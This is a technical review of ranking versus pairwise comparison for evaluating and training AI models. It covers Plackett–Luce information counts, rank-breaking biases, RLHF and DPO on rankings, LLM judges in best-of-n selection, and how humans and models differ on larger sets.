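A more useful measure is how precisely a ranking lets an evaluator estimate the items' strengths. Under the Plackett–Luce model, if the items are equally strong, choosing the best of m items provides 2(1 − 1/m) times as much information as one pairwise judgment. Ranking four items amounts to choosing the best of four, then of the remaining three, then of the last two, so it provides as much information as 1.5 + 1.33 + 1, or about 3.8, separate pairwise judgments.

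| Items ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Maximum bits | Equivalent number of separate pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 15 | 9.5 | 7.1 |
| 9 | 36 | 18.5 | 12.3 |
| 10 | 45 | 21.8 | 14.1 |

Li and colleagues instead count a ranking of four as six pairs and a best pick as three. By the calculation above, a best pick from four is worth only 1.5 pairs.

The calculation also assumes that judges order the last items as carefully as they choose the first. If a tired user picks third place at random, the ranking is worth about 2.8 pairs instead of 3.8. An evaluator who doesn't know this will also underestimate the difference between the two weakest items.

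Ranking four items therefore saves time if it takes less than 3.8 times as long as judging a pair. The simulations suggest a stricter limit of about two, since one vote on four models replaced only about two votes on pairs. The limit may be lower because the site chooses three opponents to suit one model, and those opponents may be poorly matched with each other.

### Images and long texts

Li and colleagues argue that people can take in several images or videos at once, while texts take longer to judge. They timed ten trained participants as they voted on sets of two, four and six, and describe the extra effort for four as acceptable. Longer prompts narrowed the relative difference in voting time between set sizes, because participants spent more of their time reading the prompt, which they did only once per vote.

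This study supports using sets of four for images, but it didn't include texts, so it can't show whether images suit larger sets better than texts do. The exam trial by Walland and Benton provides some indirect evidence. Ranking ten essays took 8.4 times as long as comparing two, although it involved only five times as many essays. An examiner may have to reread an essay to compare it with another, while a viewer can quickly look back at an image. Still, 8.4 is well below 14.1, the number of pairs the table equates with a ranking of ten, so larger sets remain an option for long texts.

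Whether the items share a source text or prompt may matter as much as whether they are images or texts. The translators in Zouhar and colleagues' study saved time with three translations on screen partly because they read the original only once. K-Sort Arena's users likewise read a long prompt only once. Videos may be harder to judge in sets than images, because a viewer has to watch each one and remember it.

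### Six pairs that are not six votes

Many programs for estimating strengths accept only pairwise comparisons, so researchers often split rankings into pairs, as WMT's organizers did with their five-way rankings. This practice, called rank-breaking, turns a ranking of four items into six comparisons.

Six independent comparisons between pairs of four images could turn out in 64 ways, but a ranking allows only 24 of them because it can't contain a circular preference. The six results also depend on the same impressions of the images, so an image that happens to make an unusually good impression wins all three of its pairs.

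If the four models are equally good, each is equally likely to get 0, 1, 2 or 3 wins, which gives a variance of 1.25. Three independent coin tosses have a variance of only 0.75. The true standard errors are therefore √(1.25 / 0.75) ≈ 1.29 times as large as those reported by an evaluator who treats the pairs as independent. For rankings of nine, they are 1.83 times as large. As with the exam packs, fitting a Plackett–Luce model to whole rankings avoids this error. The evaluator can also estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole rankings instead of single pairs.

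K-Sort Arena's update has the same problem, because it adds up each model's three pairs as if they were separate matches. Suppose four new models all start with μ = 0, σ = 1 and β = 1. After one ranking, the site's formula raises the winner's μ to 1.20 and reduces every model's variance σ² by 48 percent. An exact calculation with the same assumptions raises the winner's μ to only 0.73 and reduces the variance by 25 percent for the first and last models and 32 percent for the middle two. The leaderboard's uncertainties are therefore probably too small.

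### When splitting also biases the estimates

Estimates can still be right when their standard errors are too small. In *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues proved that estimates based on every pair from full rankings are consistent under the Plackett–Luce model, meaning that they approach the true strengths as the number of rankings grows. Estimates based only on neighbouring pairs, such as first against second and second against third, are not consistent unless all the items are equally strong.

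The earlier example with strengths of 4, 2 and 1 shows why. A should beat C with odds of 4 to 1. If we count only the rankings in which A and C are neighbours, the odds are 2.75 to 1. This count leaves out every ranking in which B came between them, most of which A won, and more data would not correct the error.

In simulations with ten items, using every pair was about as accurate as the standard method for whole rankings and much faster. It did worse on real rankings of ten kinds of sushi. Azari Soufiani and colleagues suggest that the Plackett–Luce model doesn't fit people's sushi preferences, in which case the two methods can converge on different answers. They also treated the standard method's result on all 5,000 rankings as the truth, which favoured that method. In *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking* (2014), Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia extended the theory to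 other models, including ones with normally distributed noise, and found a condition under which using every pair is the only consistent way to split a ranking into pairs.

Partial rankings are more troublesome because counting every known pair equally can give wrong estimates even with unlimited data, as Khetan and Oh (2016) explain in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*. They look for items that divide the rest into a better group and a worse group. The evaluator keeps only the pairs in which such an item beats those below it, and gives all of that item's pairs the same weight. In their example with six items, there are 13 known pairs, and the rule keeps six.

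The same problem affects best–worst choices. Suppose judges rank four items with strengths of 8, 4, 2 and 1 according to the Plackett–Luce model, but report only the best and the worst. The evaluator then knows the results of five of the six pairs. The missing result is always between the two middle items, and it tends to be closer to even than the true strengths imply. Among the remaining results, the second-strongest item therefore beats the third with odds of 2.2 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. Khetan and Oh's rule would keep only the best item's three wins. With four items, the evaluator can also keep all the information by adding the probabilities of the two possible full orders. This becomes impractical for larger partial rankings, where the number of possible orders can grow very quickly.

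### Rankings as training data

Developers also use rankings to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and developers then train the language model to produce answers with higher predicted rewards. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT. To collect comparisons faster, the researchers had labelers rank four to nine answers to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs.

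At first, the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. The reward model then overfitted, learning details of the training examples that didn't help with new ones. An answer from a set of nine appeared in eight pairs, so it could affect eight training updates in one pass through the data. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in one update and averaging their losses. The reward model's predictions on new data improved greatly. Training also took less computation, because the reward model processed each answer only once.

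Averaging also changes how much each prompt counts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that prompts with more answers would otherwise dominate training. Without averaging, a ranking of nine answers would count six times as much as a ranking of four, whereas averaging makes them count equally. By the earlier calculation, the ranking of nine contains about three times as much information, so neither weighting matches the information available.

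Keeping the pairs together doesn't make the labelers more accurate. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, each labeler would err about 16 percent of the time, roughly three times the rate in K-Sort Arena's simulations.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compared InstructGPT's method, which splits each ranking into pairs, with fitting a Plackett–Luce model to the whole ranking. They proved that both methods approach the true rewards if the model holds and the reward is a weighted sum of known features. With enough data, the whole-ranking method has smaller errors. In their simulations, its advantage was larger with nine answers than with four. We calculate that, when the answers are equally good, splitting keeps about 94 percent of the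 information in a ranking of four and 88 percent in a ranking of nine, so InstructGPT's method lost fairly little.

Zhu and colleagues also found that, with either method, a language model that picks the answer with the highest estimated reward can keep choosing badly if the data contain few comparisons of some kinds of answers. This can happen even with a great deal of data. They recommend lowering the estimated reward of answers that the data cover poorly.

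### Pairwise and listwise training on the same data

Newer methods often skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model directly to make preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. The original version uses pairs, and later versions use rankings. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) correctly notes that a ranking is more informative than any single pair taken from it. However, a developer who has a ranking can train on all of its pairs.

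Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, compared DPO on pairs with a Plackett–Luce version of DPO on rankings of five answers, using the same number of training steps for both. They measured how well the trained model's own probabilities reproduced the ranking. For a small Qwen model, the correlation was 0.031 before training, 0.100 after training on pairs and 0.113 after rankings. For two other models, rankings improved the correlation by only 0.005 over pairs. Using equal numbers of steps may also favour rankings, because each ranking contains five answers and each pair only two.

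The training formula made a larger difference. Haldar and colleagues' new ranked formula reached 0.165 on the same small model. Their test of answer quality did not include pairwise DPO, so it can't show whether training on rankings produces better answers than training on pairs.

The evidence for image generators is similar. *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) trained the image generator SDXL on 58,000 prompts, with images from four generators and labels from five automatic preference models. Its ranking method still adds up losses over pairs, but gives more weight to mistakes that affect the ranking more, as LambdaRank does in search.

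| Training | Prompt following | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.65 | 0.72 |
| Pairs, random labels | 75.66 | 0.74 |
| Pairs, one preference model | 78.04 | 0.83 |
| Pairs, five preference models | 78.84 | 0.81 |
| Ranking, five preference models | 79.26 | 0.81 |

Switching from pairs to rankings added 0.42 points for prompt following and nothing for visual quality. Even training on random labels added 1.01 points, presumably because the model still learned from images made by other generators. Better labels and better images therefore helped more than the ranked loss.

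*Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) gives a reason to expect listwise training to help more when labels are noisy. Pairwise training can push a good image down too far after one unlucky loss, while a listwise method can take into account how the image ranks among all those for the prompt. As with ListNet in search, this argument concerns the training loss, not the judging. In the experiments on Qwen and SDXL, automatic models ranked the answers or images by scoring them.

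## Language models choosing the best of several answers

Developers also use reward models and LLM judges to choose between finished answers. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers to the same prompt, and the user sees only the one a judge picks. Extra answers take little compute to generate, so the benefit depends largely on how well the judge picks.

### Recovery

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measures the benefit by recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge secures:

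recovery = (judge's pick − random pick) / (best answer − random pick)

Each term is an average quality over all prompts. Suppose four answers to one prompt have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick averages 0.7425, so the possible gain is 0.1575. A judge that gives all four the same score has to pick at random and recovers nothing. A judge that ties the first two answers for first place averages 0.80 and recovers 37 percent. If the judge always picks the second-best answer, recovery is −27 percent, because 0.70 is below the average of the four. If the second answer's quality were 0.89, the same choice would recover 91 percent. Recovery therefore depends on how much quality each mistake loses, while accuracy only measures how often the judge picks the best answer.

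### Good correlation, poor choices

Landesberg tested GPT-5 on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models, three of them from the same 70-billion-parameter model. GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared the scores with reference scores that came with the data.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation with the reference, all answers | 0.47 |
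| Correlation among answers to the same prompt | 0.27 |
| Pairs of answers with equal scores | 66.5% |
| Best answer picked | 31.6% |
| Recovery | 21.0% |

The overall correlation of 0.47 is misleading because most of the variation in scores is between prompts (81 percent for the reference scores and 74 percent for GPT-5's). Some prompts get poor answers from every model, and GPT-5 often gives those answers low scores. We calculate that agreement about answers to the same prompt contributes only about 0.06 of the correlation. A judge that gave every answer its prompt's average score would keep most of the correlation but would choose among answers to the same prompt no better than chance.

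GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and in a sample of 500 prompts, two or more answers shared the top score 99 percent of the time. Landesberg concluded that coarse scores are not the whole problem because rounding them to 20 levels did not change recovery, but this test could show little, since the scores already had about 20 levels. Averaging five scores for each answer gives better evidence. It cut the share of prompts with tied top scores from 99 to 29 percent, but GPT-5's accuracy at finding the best answer on those 500 prompts rose only from 48.4 to 51.4 percent.

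The answers included in a test also affect how well a judge appears to perform. Each prompt had a fifth, deliberately bad answer, which the main test left out. Including it raised the overall correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2 percent, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the similar answers apart.

### Direct comparison and its limits

Landesberg then asked GPT-5 which answer was better in each of 7,000 pairs, allowing ties. The table compares these verdicts with the separate scores for the same pairs.

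| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Correct when not tied | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Correct, counting ties as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery, best of two | 21.1% | 61.2% |

Most of the improvement came from breaking ties. If the comparisons had been right only 75.2 percent of the time, the drop in ties alone would have raised the third row to about 74 percent. When GPT-5's scores tied but one answer was better according to the reference, GPT-5's comparisons named a winner in 97.9 percent of cases and the right one in 78.5 percent. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) likewise attributes the weakness of separate scores for computer code mainly to ties. Landesberg's recovery figures are somewhat inflated, however, because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer.

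Comparisons also helped with four answers. For 3,741 prompts with some pairwise data, recovery was 51.3 percent when counting wins and 20.7 percent when using separate scores. But almost none of these prompts had all six possible comparisons. If the data were the same 7,000 pairs, each prompt had about two on average. We calculate that even a perfect judge would recover only 55 to 66 percent from two random pairs, depending on how the wins are counted. The 51.3 percent may therefore partly depend on which pairs were available.

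Landesberg ran a stricter test and got the opposite result. The judge compared every pair of answers in a full round-robin, the answer with the most wins was chosen, and Landesberg counted the tokens used.

| Judge | Prompts | Separate scores | All six pairs | Four of the six pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

The figures are recovery rates. Comparing every pair of answers in a full round-robin used about twice as many tokens as scoring each answer separately, but had a lower recovery rate. Comparing only four of the pairs used the same number of tokens as separate scoring and still recovered less.

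Both results can hold, because the benefit of comparison depends on what separate scoring misses. GPT-5's separate scores recovered 79.8 percent here, compared with 21 percent in the main study, so they left much less for comparisons to add. The samples are also small. Scaling up the uncertainty from the main study gives each recovery figure a margin of about ±16 points with 100 prompts and ±25 points with 40. The difference between the two formats should be more precise than that because both used the same prompts, but gaps of 11 and 14 points could still be due to chance.

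A round-robin can also gain little if the judge is weak. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) proves that a round-robin always picks an acceptable answer if the judge correctly decides every comparison between an acceptable and an unacceptable answer. Each acceptable answer then beats all the unacceptable ones, while an unacceptable answer can beat only other unacceptable ones and so finishes with fewer wins. Real judges don't meet this condition. With the four answers of quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, if the judge prefers the best answer in 80 percent of the comparisons that include it and decides the other pairs at random, the round-robin picks the best answer 64 percent of the time and recovers 52 percent of the gain. If the judge prefers the best answer in only 60 percent of those comparisons, recovery falls to 15 percent.

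The choice of judge mattered more than the format. Landesberg had five models score each answer separately for the same sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Correlation, all answers | Correlation, same prompt | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

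GPT-4.1 mini had a higher within-prompt correlation than Claude Sonnet 4 but a lower recovery, so the correlation is only a rough guide to recovery. Recovery can drop sharply when one model writes all the answers, as is common in practice. In a pilot with 24 prompts and four answers from Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini had an overall correlation of 0.70 but a recovery of only 2.2 percent.

### Reading the judge's probabilities

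A judge that gives two answers the same score may still favour one of them, and probability-weighted averages like those of Licht and colleagues can reveal this. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares such averages with the judge's most likely verdict in several formats. It mainly uses RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The table shows how often two of the paper's four judges picked the better answer when they gave no reasoning first.

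| Judge and format | Most likely verdict | Average verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, separate scores | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o, both answers scored in one prompt | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-4o, better answer chosen | 89.7% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, separate scores | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, both answers scored in one prompt | 75.2% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, better answer chosen | 58.9% | 68.6% |

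GPT-4o did 5.7 points better choosing between two answers than scoring them separately when the most likely verdicts were used, but only 2.5 points better when the averages were used. More than half of the advantage of comparison therefore came from information that is lost in the usual practice of taking the most likely score. For Llama, averaged separate scores were the best of the six methods. The average beat the most likely verdict in 92 of 120 cases across all models, formats and data sets for single answers and pairs.

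Ties explain most of the gain. On a scale from 1 to 9, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied for 17 percent of the pairs, and the averages identified the right answer in 72 percent of those. A scale from 1 to 99 did not help GPT-4o, whose most likely scores then tied for 20 percent of pairs.

Asking the judge for a short explanation before the score often made results worse, because the judge then put most of its probability on one number. When researchers averaged the judges' scores, leaving out the explanation was better in 30 of 40 cases. The judges were models from 2024, so this may not apply to newer models trained to reason at length.

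Probabilities are also useful when a judge changes its verdict after the answers swap places. If the judge gives answer A a 90 percent chance of being better in one order and 40 percent in the other, the two verdicts conflict and produce a tie, but the average of 65 percent favours A. When Llama could choose A, B or a tie, averaging the probabilities before determining the verdict raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7 to 73.1 percent.

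Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rank six or seven answers in one prompt. On MT-Bench, with six answers per prompt, the rankings put 86.8 percent of pairs in the right order. Averaging separate scores gave 83.2 percent, and averaging choices between two answers gave 85.9 percent. One ranking did as well as the pairwise choices, which would take 30 calls for six answers shown in both orders. Making GPT-4o write out every pairwise preference before the ranking lowered accuracy to 83.7 percent. Averaging the probabilities reduced the size of the errors in the rankings but made little difference to accuracy. The researchers recommend separate scores for small judges and pairwise choices for large ones, with a direct ranking as the alternative that needs fewer calls.

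### One prompt or a tournament

These accuracy figures cover all the pairs in a set, but best-of-n selection only requires finding the best answer. *GenSelect* (2025) argues for showing a reasoning model all n answers at once, because scoring answers separately makes little use of the model's ability to compare them, and comparing them in pairs takes much more compute as n grows. With eight answers, a round-robin takes 28 comparisons. A knockout takes only seven, but one wrong verdict can eliminate the best answer. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) proposes a compromise that starts by arranging the candidates in a ring and comparing neighbours, so that each candidate appears once first and once second. It then selects some candidates as pivots for further comparisons and returns the candidate with the highest share of wins.

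*Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested three judging formats on an agent that completes computer tasks by typing commands. At every step, the 9-billion-parameter model TMAX-9B proposed eight commands, and a judge chose which one to run.

| Judge | Format | Calls per step | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One command, no choice | 0 | 50.0% |
| TMAX-9B | All eight in one prompt | 1 | 51.0% |
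| TMAX-9B | Every pair | 28 | 54.8% |
| TMAX-9B, trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts | Every pair | 28 | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | All eight in one prompt | 1 | 68.0% |

Scoring answers separately worked only slightly better than the single prompt. Comparing every pair worked best with the untrained judge, but it produced about 125,700 tokens of judging per task attempt, compared with 7,000 for separate scores and 600 for the single prompt. The percentages correspond to 98 tasks attempted three times each, so the pairwise judge completed 11 more attempts out of 294 than the single-prompt judge, which is less than one standard error if the attempts are independent. If the gain is real, it could come from averaging over 28 calls rather than from comparing pairs. Replacing the judge with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, raised completion by 17 percentage points with no change of format.

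The judge's criteria can matter more than the number of answers it sees at once. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) compares several ways of choosing one of eight answers. In one, a smaller model checked each answer separately against five criteria, such as sound logic, and approved or rejected it on each. In another, the same model compared answers in a knockout, with one vote for each criterion. A third method used a knockout with five votes on which answer was better overall. The table gives the percentage of selected answers that were correct on AIME, a mathematics competition, and on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

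| Selection method | GPT-5.2, AIME | GPT-5.2, HLE | Gemini 3.1 Pro, AIME | Gemini 3.1 Pro, HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 66.0 | 12.0 | 96.7 | 48.0 |
| Separate approvals, five criteria | 78.0 | 12.7 | 96.7 | 46.3 |
| Knockout, general question | 69.3 | 11.0 | 95.3 | 43.3 |
| Knockout, five criteria | 82.7 | 15.0 | 98.0 | 49.7 |

With the same criteria, comparing answers added 1.3 to 4.7 points. Replacing the general question with specific criteria added more in every column, from 2.7 to 13.3 points. Separate approvals beat the general knockout in nine of the ten combinations of these two models and five tasks.

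As in the search tests, a coarse scale may explain part of the gain from comparison. Five yes-or-no votes allow only six possible totals, and Guan and Du broke ties at random. The knockout also needed 70 calls instead of 40 and up to about four times as many input tokens.

In matches between a correct and an incorrect answer, the correct one won the majority of the five votes 78.4 to 92.3 percent of the time, depending on the task and model. If only one of eight answers is correct, it has to win three matches in a row, which would happen 48 to 79 percent of the time at those rates. A correct answer is usually more likely to win the knockout when there are several, because one can lose while another advances.

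Training a judge can also help more than letting it compare answers in a prompt. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model chose from 16 solutions in one prompt. It was right on 35.6 percent of AIME problems and took about 130 seconds per set. A trained verifier was right on 46.2 percent and took 0.006 seconds. Results from such a small model are weak evidence of how well a leading model would choose from a long prompt.

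### One right answer against three wrong ones

RewardBench tested judges on pairs. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), has 1,865 prompts, most with one correct answer and three wrong ones. A judge has to rank the correct answer above all three, so guessing is right 25 percent of the time instead of 50. Prompts in one of the six categories, Ties, have several correct answers and separate scoring rules. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* than on the original.

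The extra wrong answers could explain the drop in scores even if the prompts were no harder, although Malik and colleagues present the new benchmark as harder and most of its prompts are new. By the calculation used for the ten-caption task, a judge that picks the right answer over one wrong answer 90 percent of the time should pick it over three wrong answers 9 / (9 + 3), or 75 percent, of the time. The table applies this calculation to scores that Malik and colleagues report for reward models they trained.

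| Reward model | RewardBench, pairs | Predicted for four answers | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest RewardBench 2 score | 88.9% | 72.7% | 72.6% |
| Second model in their list | 85.9% | 67.0% | 68.0% |
| Ninth model in their list | 77.0% | 52.7% | 49.8% |
| Tenth model in their list | 67.9% | 41.4% | 41.4% |

Over all 17 models in the list, the average fell from 76.8 to 56.6 percent, close to the predicted 56.0 percent. Two errors cancelling out could explain the close match. If difficulty varies between prompts, the calculation predicts too low a score, and harder prompts could have lowered the actual scores by a similar amount. These reward models score each answer separately, so seeing more answers at once can't have caused the drop.

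*RMGAP* (2026) reports pairwise and best-of-four accuracy for the same items, which avoids the problem of changing prompts. It calls best-of-four accuracy stricter because one ranking error makes the whole item wrong.

RewardBench 2 scores predict how useful a reward model is for best-of-n selection. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers on seven other benchmarks, and the results had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' RewardBench 2 scores.

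The benchmark's leaderboard is less useful for comparing formats because Malik and colleagues published only the better of two results for each LLM judge, one from picking the best of four answers in one prompt and the other from rating each answer from 1 to 10. They note that the ratings often tied, in which case the judge received partial credit. *Open Rubric System* (2026) uses a stricter rule for pairwise judges, requiring the correct answer to beat each of the three wrong ones, with every pair judged in both orders.

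In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) reported results for all three formats, using four of the benchmark's categories and 13 models with at most 8 billion parameters. The models averaged 17.3 percent when they rated answers separately, 19.7 percent when they compared pairs and 21.0 percent when they ranked all four answers. All three averages are below the 25 percent expected from guessing, and one model scored 1.7 percent with pairs. Scores that low suggest that the models often produced ties or failed to give a usable verdict, so the small gaps between formats may have little to do with how well they judged. The same models averaged 34.5 percent with a method that scores one answer at a time. The model guesses the instruction from the answer, and the score is the overlap in wording between that guess and the real instruction.

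A judge's success at picking the best answer is also weak evidence that it can rank the rest, which matters when developers train a model on the relative quality of many answers. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) therefore tested judges in *IF-RewardBench* on sets of about seven answers to instructions with several requirements. Gemini 3 Pro's rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.609 with the reference order, compared with 0.755 for people. Checking each requirement separately worked better than asking which of two answers was better overall.

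## Why people and language models respond differently to larger sets

Wen and colleagues compared people and models on the same sets of answers, as did Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, which used a consistency test called SAGE. Judges in SAGE see only two answers at a time, so it can't show how larger sets affect people or models. It does show how much the two differ on pairs, which is the starting point for any explanation.

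### The same pairs for people and models

SAGE has 650 questions with six answers each. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easy version, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six in the hard version. The judge compares each of the 15 possible pairs in both orders, which gives 30 verdicts per question.

Feng and colleagues calculate two scores from these verdicts, and neither needs an answer key. The reversal rate is the share of pairs that receive conflicting verdicts in the two orders, including pairs where only one verdict is a tie. The repair count is the smallest number of verdicts that must change to produce a consistent ranking of all six answers, with ties allowed.

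| Judge | Reversal rate, easy | Reversal rate, hard | Repair count, easy | Repair count, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 | 0.250 | 1.09 | 4.08 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.098 | 0.331 | 1.49 | 5.18 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.143 | 0.436 | 2.16 | 6.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.221 | 0.573 | 3.41 | 8.87 |
| People | 0.145 | 0.332 | 2.24 | 6.52 |

The comparison that makes Gemini 2.5 Pro look more consistent than people is unfair to people. Feng and colleagues had 20 graduate students judge a sample of 50 questions, and gave the two orders of each pair to different students so that nobody could repeat a remembered verdict. The human reversal rate therefore includes ordinary disagreement between two people, while each model's rate compares the model with itself.

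Disagreement between students could account for the entire human reversal rate of 0.332, which means that two students agreed on about 67 percent of the hard pairs. Feng and colleagues cite similar agreement between people, 63 and 66 percent, in two other collections of answers. A fairer comparison would have a different model judge the second order, or have the same student judge it some weeks later.

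The repair count adds less information than it seems to, because every reversed pair needs at least one change. The count therefore can't be lower than 15 times the reversal rate. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the easy sets, that minimum is 1.08 and the actual count is 1.09. On the hard sets, the count exceeds the minimum by about 1.5 changes for people and about 0.3 for Gemini. The human excess is again hard to interpret, because combined verdicts from several students can form a circle even if each student has a consistent order in mind.

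Feng and colleagues suggest that models are inconsistent because their criteria shift with the answers they are comparing, much as context effects shift human preferences. To test this, they had the model write one rubric (a list of criteria) per question and use it for every pair. Reversals fell by 16.1 percent and repair counts by 11.0 percent, so most of the inconsistency remained. Their explanation also doesn't easily account for the drop in reversals, because both orders of a pair contain the same two answers, so criteria that depend on the answers should not change between them. The rubric may instead have made close decisions firmer.

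A rubric can also introduce order effects. According to *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), some models tend to choose the first score option in the rubric more often, and others the last. When one prompt covers several criteria, their order also changes the scores. Averaging over a few random orders reduced the resulting error for most of the models.

### Reading, memory and effort

The students took 7.3 minutes per pair on the easy sets and 10.4 minutes on the hard ones, which shows why long texts are a problem for people. Feng and colleagues attribute the extra time to greater mental effort, but longer answers could also explain it.

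A larger set should save reading time. Feng and colleagues report that hard comparisons average 1,911 tokens and assume that human labellers read 260 tokens a minute, which works out to about 7.4 minutes per pair. Comparing six answers in all fifteen possible pairs would take about 110 minutes, because each answer would appear five times. Reading each answer once would take about 22 minutes, but the labeller would have to remember the first answer while reading the sixth. Walland and Benton's examiners spent more time per essay with packs of ten than with pairs, which suggests that they reread some essays.

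Working memory, the small store of information a person can keep in mind at once, plausibly limits how many texts people can compare in a set, but no experiment appears to have tested this by varying the number of texts. The nearest evidence comes from simpler material. In *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, people ranked ten life values on more than one occasion. Their middle ranks changed most, and best–worst choices from sets of five or six were more reliable than the rankings. Memory need not explain why the middle ranks changed most, since a middle item can move up or down, while the top item can only move down.

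People may also put less effort into larger sets. *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload* describes an experiment in which people chose from sets of four different sizes. The researchers used each person's earlier ratings to compare the chosen item with the best one on display. Choices got worse overall as the sets grew (p < 0.001), but most of the decline occurred in the condition meant to make choosing easier, where the options were more appealing. Performance hardly changed in the more demanding condition.

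A fixed limit on memory would not predict that pattern, but it might arise if people put in less effort when every option looks good. The measure may exaggerate the decline, though, because ratings fluctuate. The top-rated item in a large set is more likely to rank first because of one unusually high rating, so people who choose a different item are not always making a mistake.

Fatigue depends on the number of tasks as well as their size. *Discrete choice experiments*, a guide for researchers running choice surveys, reports some evidence that answers become noisier and more people drop out as the number of questions approaches 20, but notes that noisier answers need not bias the results and that the first few answers can be noisy too. Larger sets could therefore reduce fatigue if they cut the number of tasks enough. Walland and Benton's trial did not measure how accuracy changed as the examiners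 worked.

### Seeing an average at a glance

For some material, people can judge a whole group without remembering its members, an ability psychologists call ensemble perception. *Value associations bias ensemble perception* describes the experiment by Ariely that first demonstrated it. People saw up to 16 circles of different sizes for half a second, then judged whether a new circle was larger or smaller than the group's average. Their estimates of the average were accurate to within about 4 percent, but they could not tell whether a particular circle had been in the group. According to *Remembering Sets*, the number of circles did not affect their accuracy.

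This looks like a mechanism for comparing groups, and it would make large sets easy for people. But researchers disagree about how it works. *The numerosity and mean size of multiple objects are perceived independently* sets out the two main views, that people process all the objects at once or that they sample a few. Even a small sample can give a useful estimate of the average. We calculate that the average size of four circles drawn at random from 16 varies less than half as much as the size of a single circle.

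Ensemble perception can also distort judgments of individual items. Alwis and Haberman (2020), in *Emotional judgments of scenes are influenced by unintentional averaging*, had people rate how positive or negative single pictures of scenes felt. The same people then saw the pictures in sets of four and rated one of them again. On most trials, the new rating moved towards the average of the set, although the other pictures were irrelevant to the task. This is the opposite of the contrast effect that Thurstone described. The shift may not matter for judging the group as a whole, but it obscures some of the differences needed to rank its members.

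The evidence extends beyond circles to orientation, speed, facial expression, trustworthiness and even the value of written numbers, all listed in *Depressive Tendency Biases Ensemble Perception of Emotional Faces*. Captions and essays are different because people have to read them one after another. No experiment appears to have shown that readers can perceive the average quality of several texts at a glance. The crowd workers showed no sign of this ability, since they did no better with ten captions than with one.

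### Position bias and repeatability

Unlike a person, a language model does not need to hold the first answer in memory, because the whole set is in its prompt. An answer's position in the prompt can still affect the verdict. Norman and colleagues report two measures of this effect: a position-bias score, which is how far the first slot's share of wins lies from one half, and a flip rate, which is the share of pairs whose verdict changes when the answers swap places.

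If a judge picks the same answer in both orders, each slot gets one win. One slot can therefore win more often overall only if the judge picks that slot in both orders for some pairs, which means changing its answer. Without ties, the flip rate must be at least twice the position-bias score, so Qwen 3 8B's score of 0.192 would imply that at least 38 percent of pairs flipped.

Yet this model had the highest test–retest reliability in the study, at 0.992. A repeat test uses the same prompt, so a steady preference for the first slot raises the reliability score. The preference can be detected only by swapping the answers.

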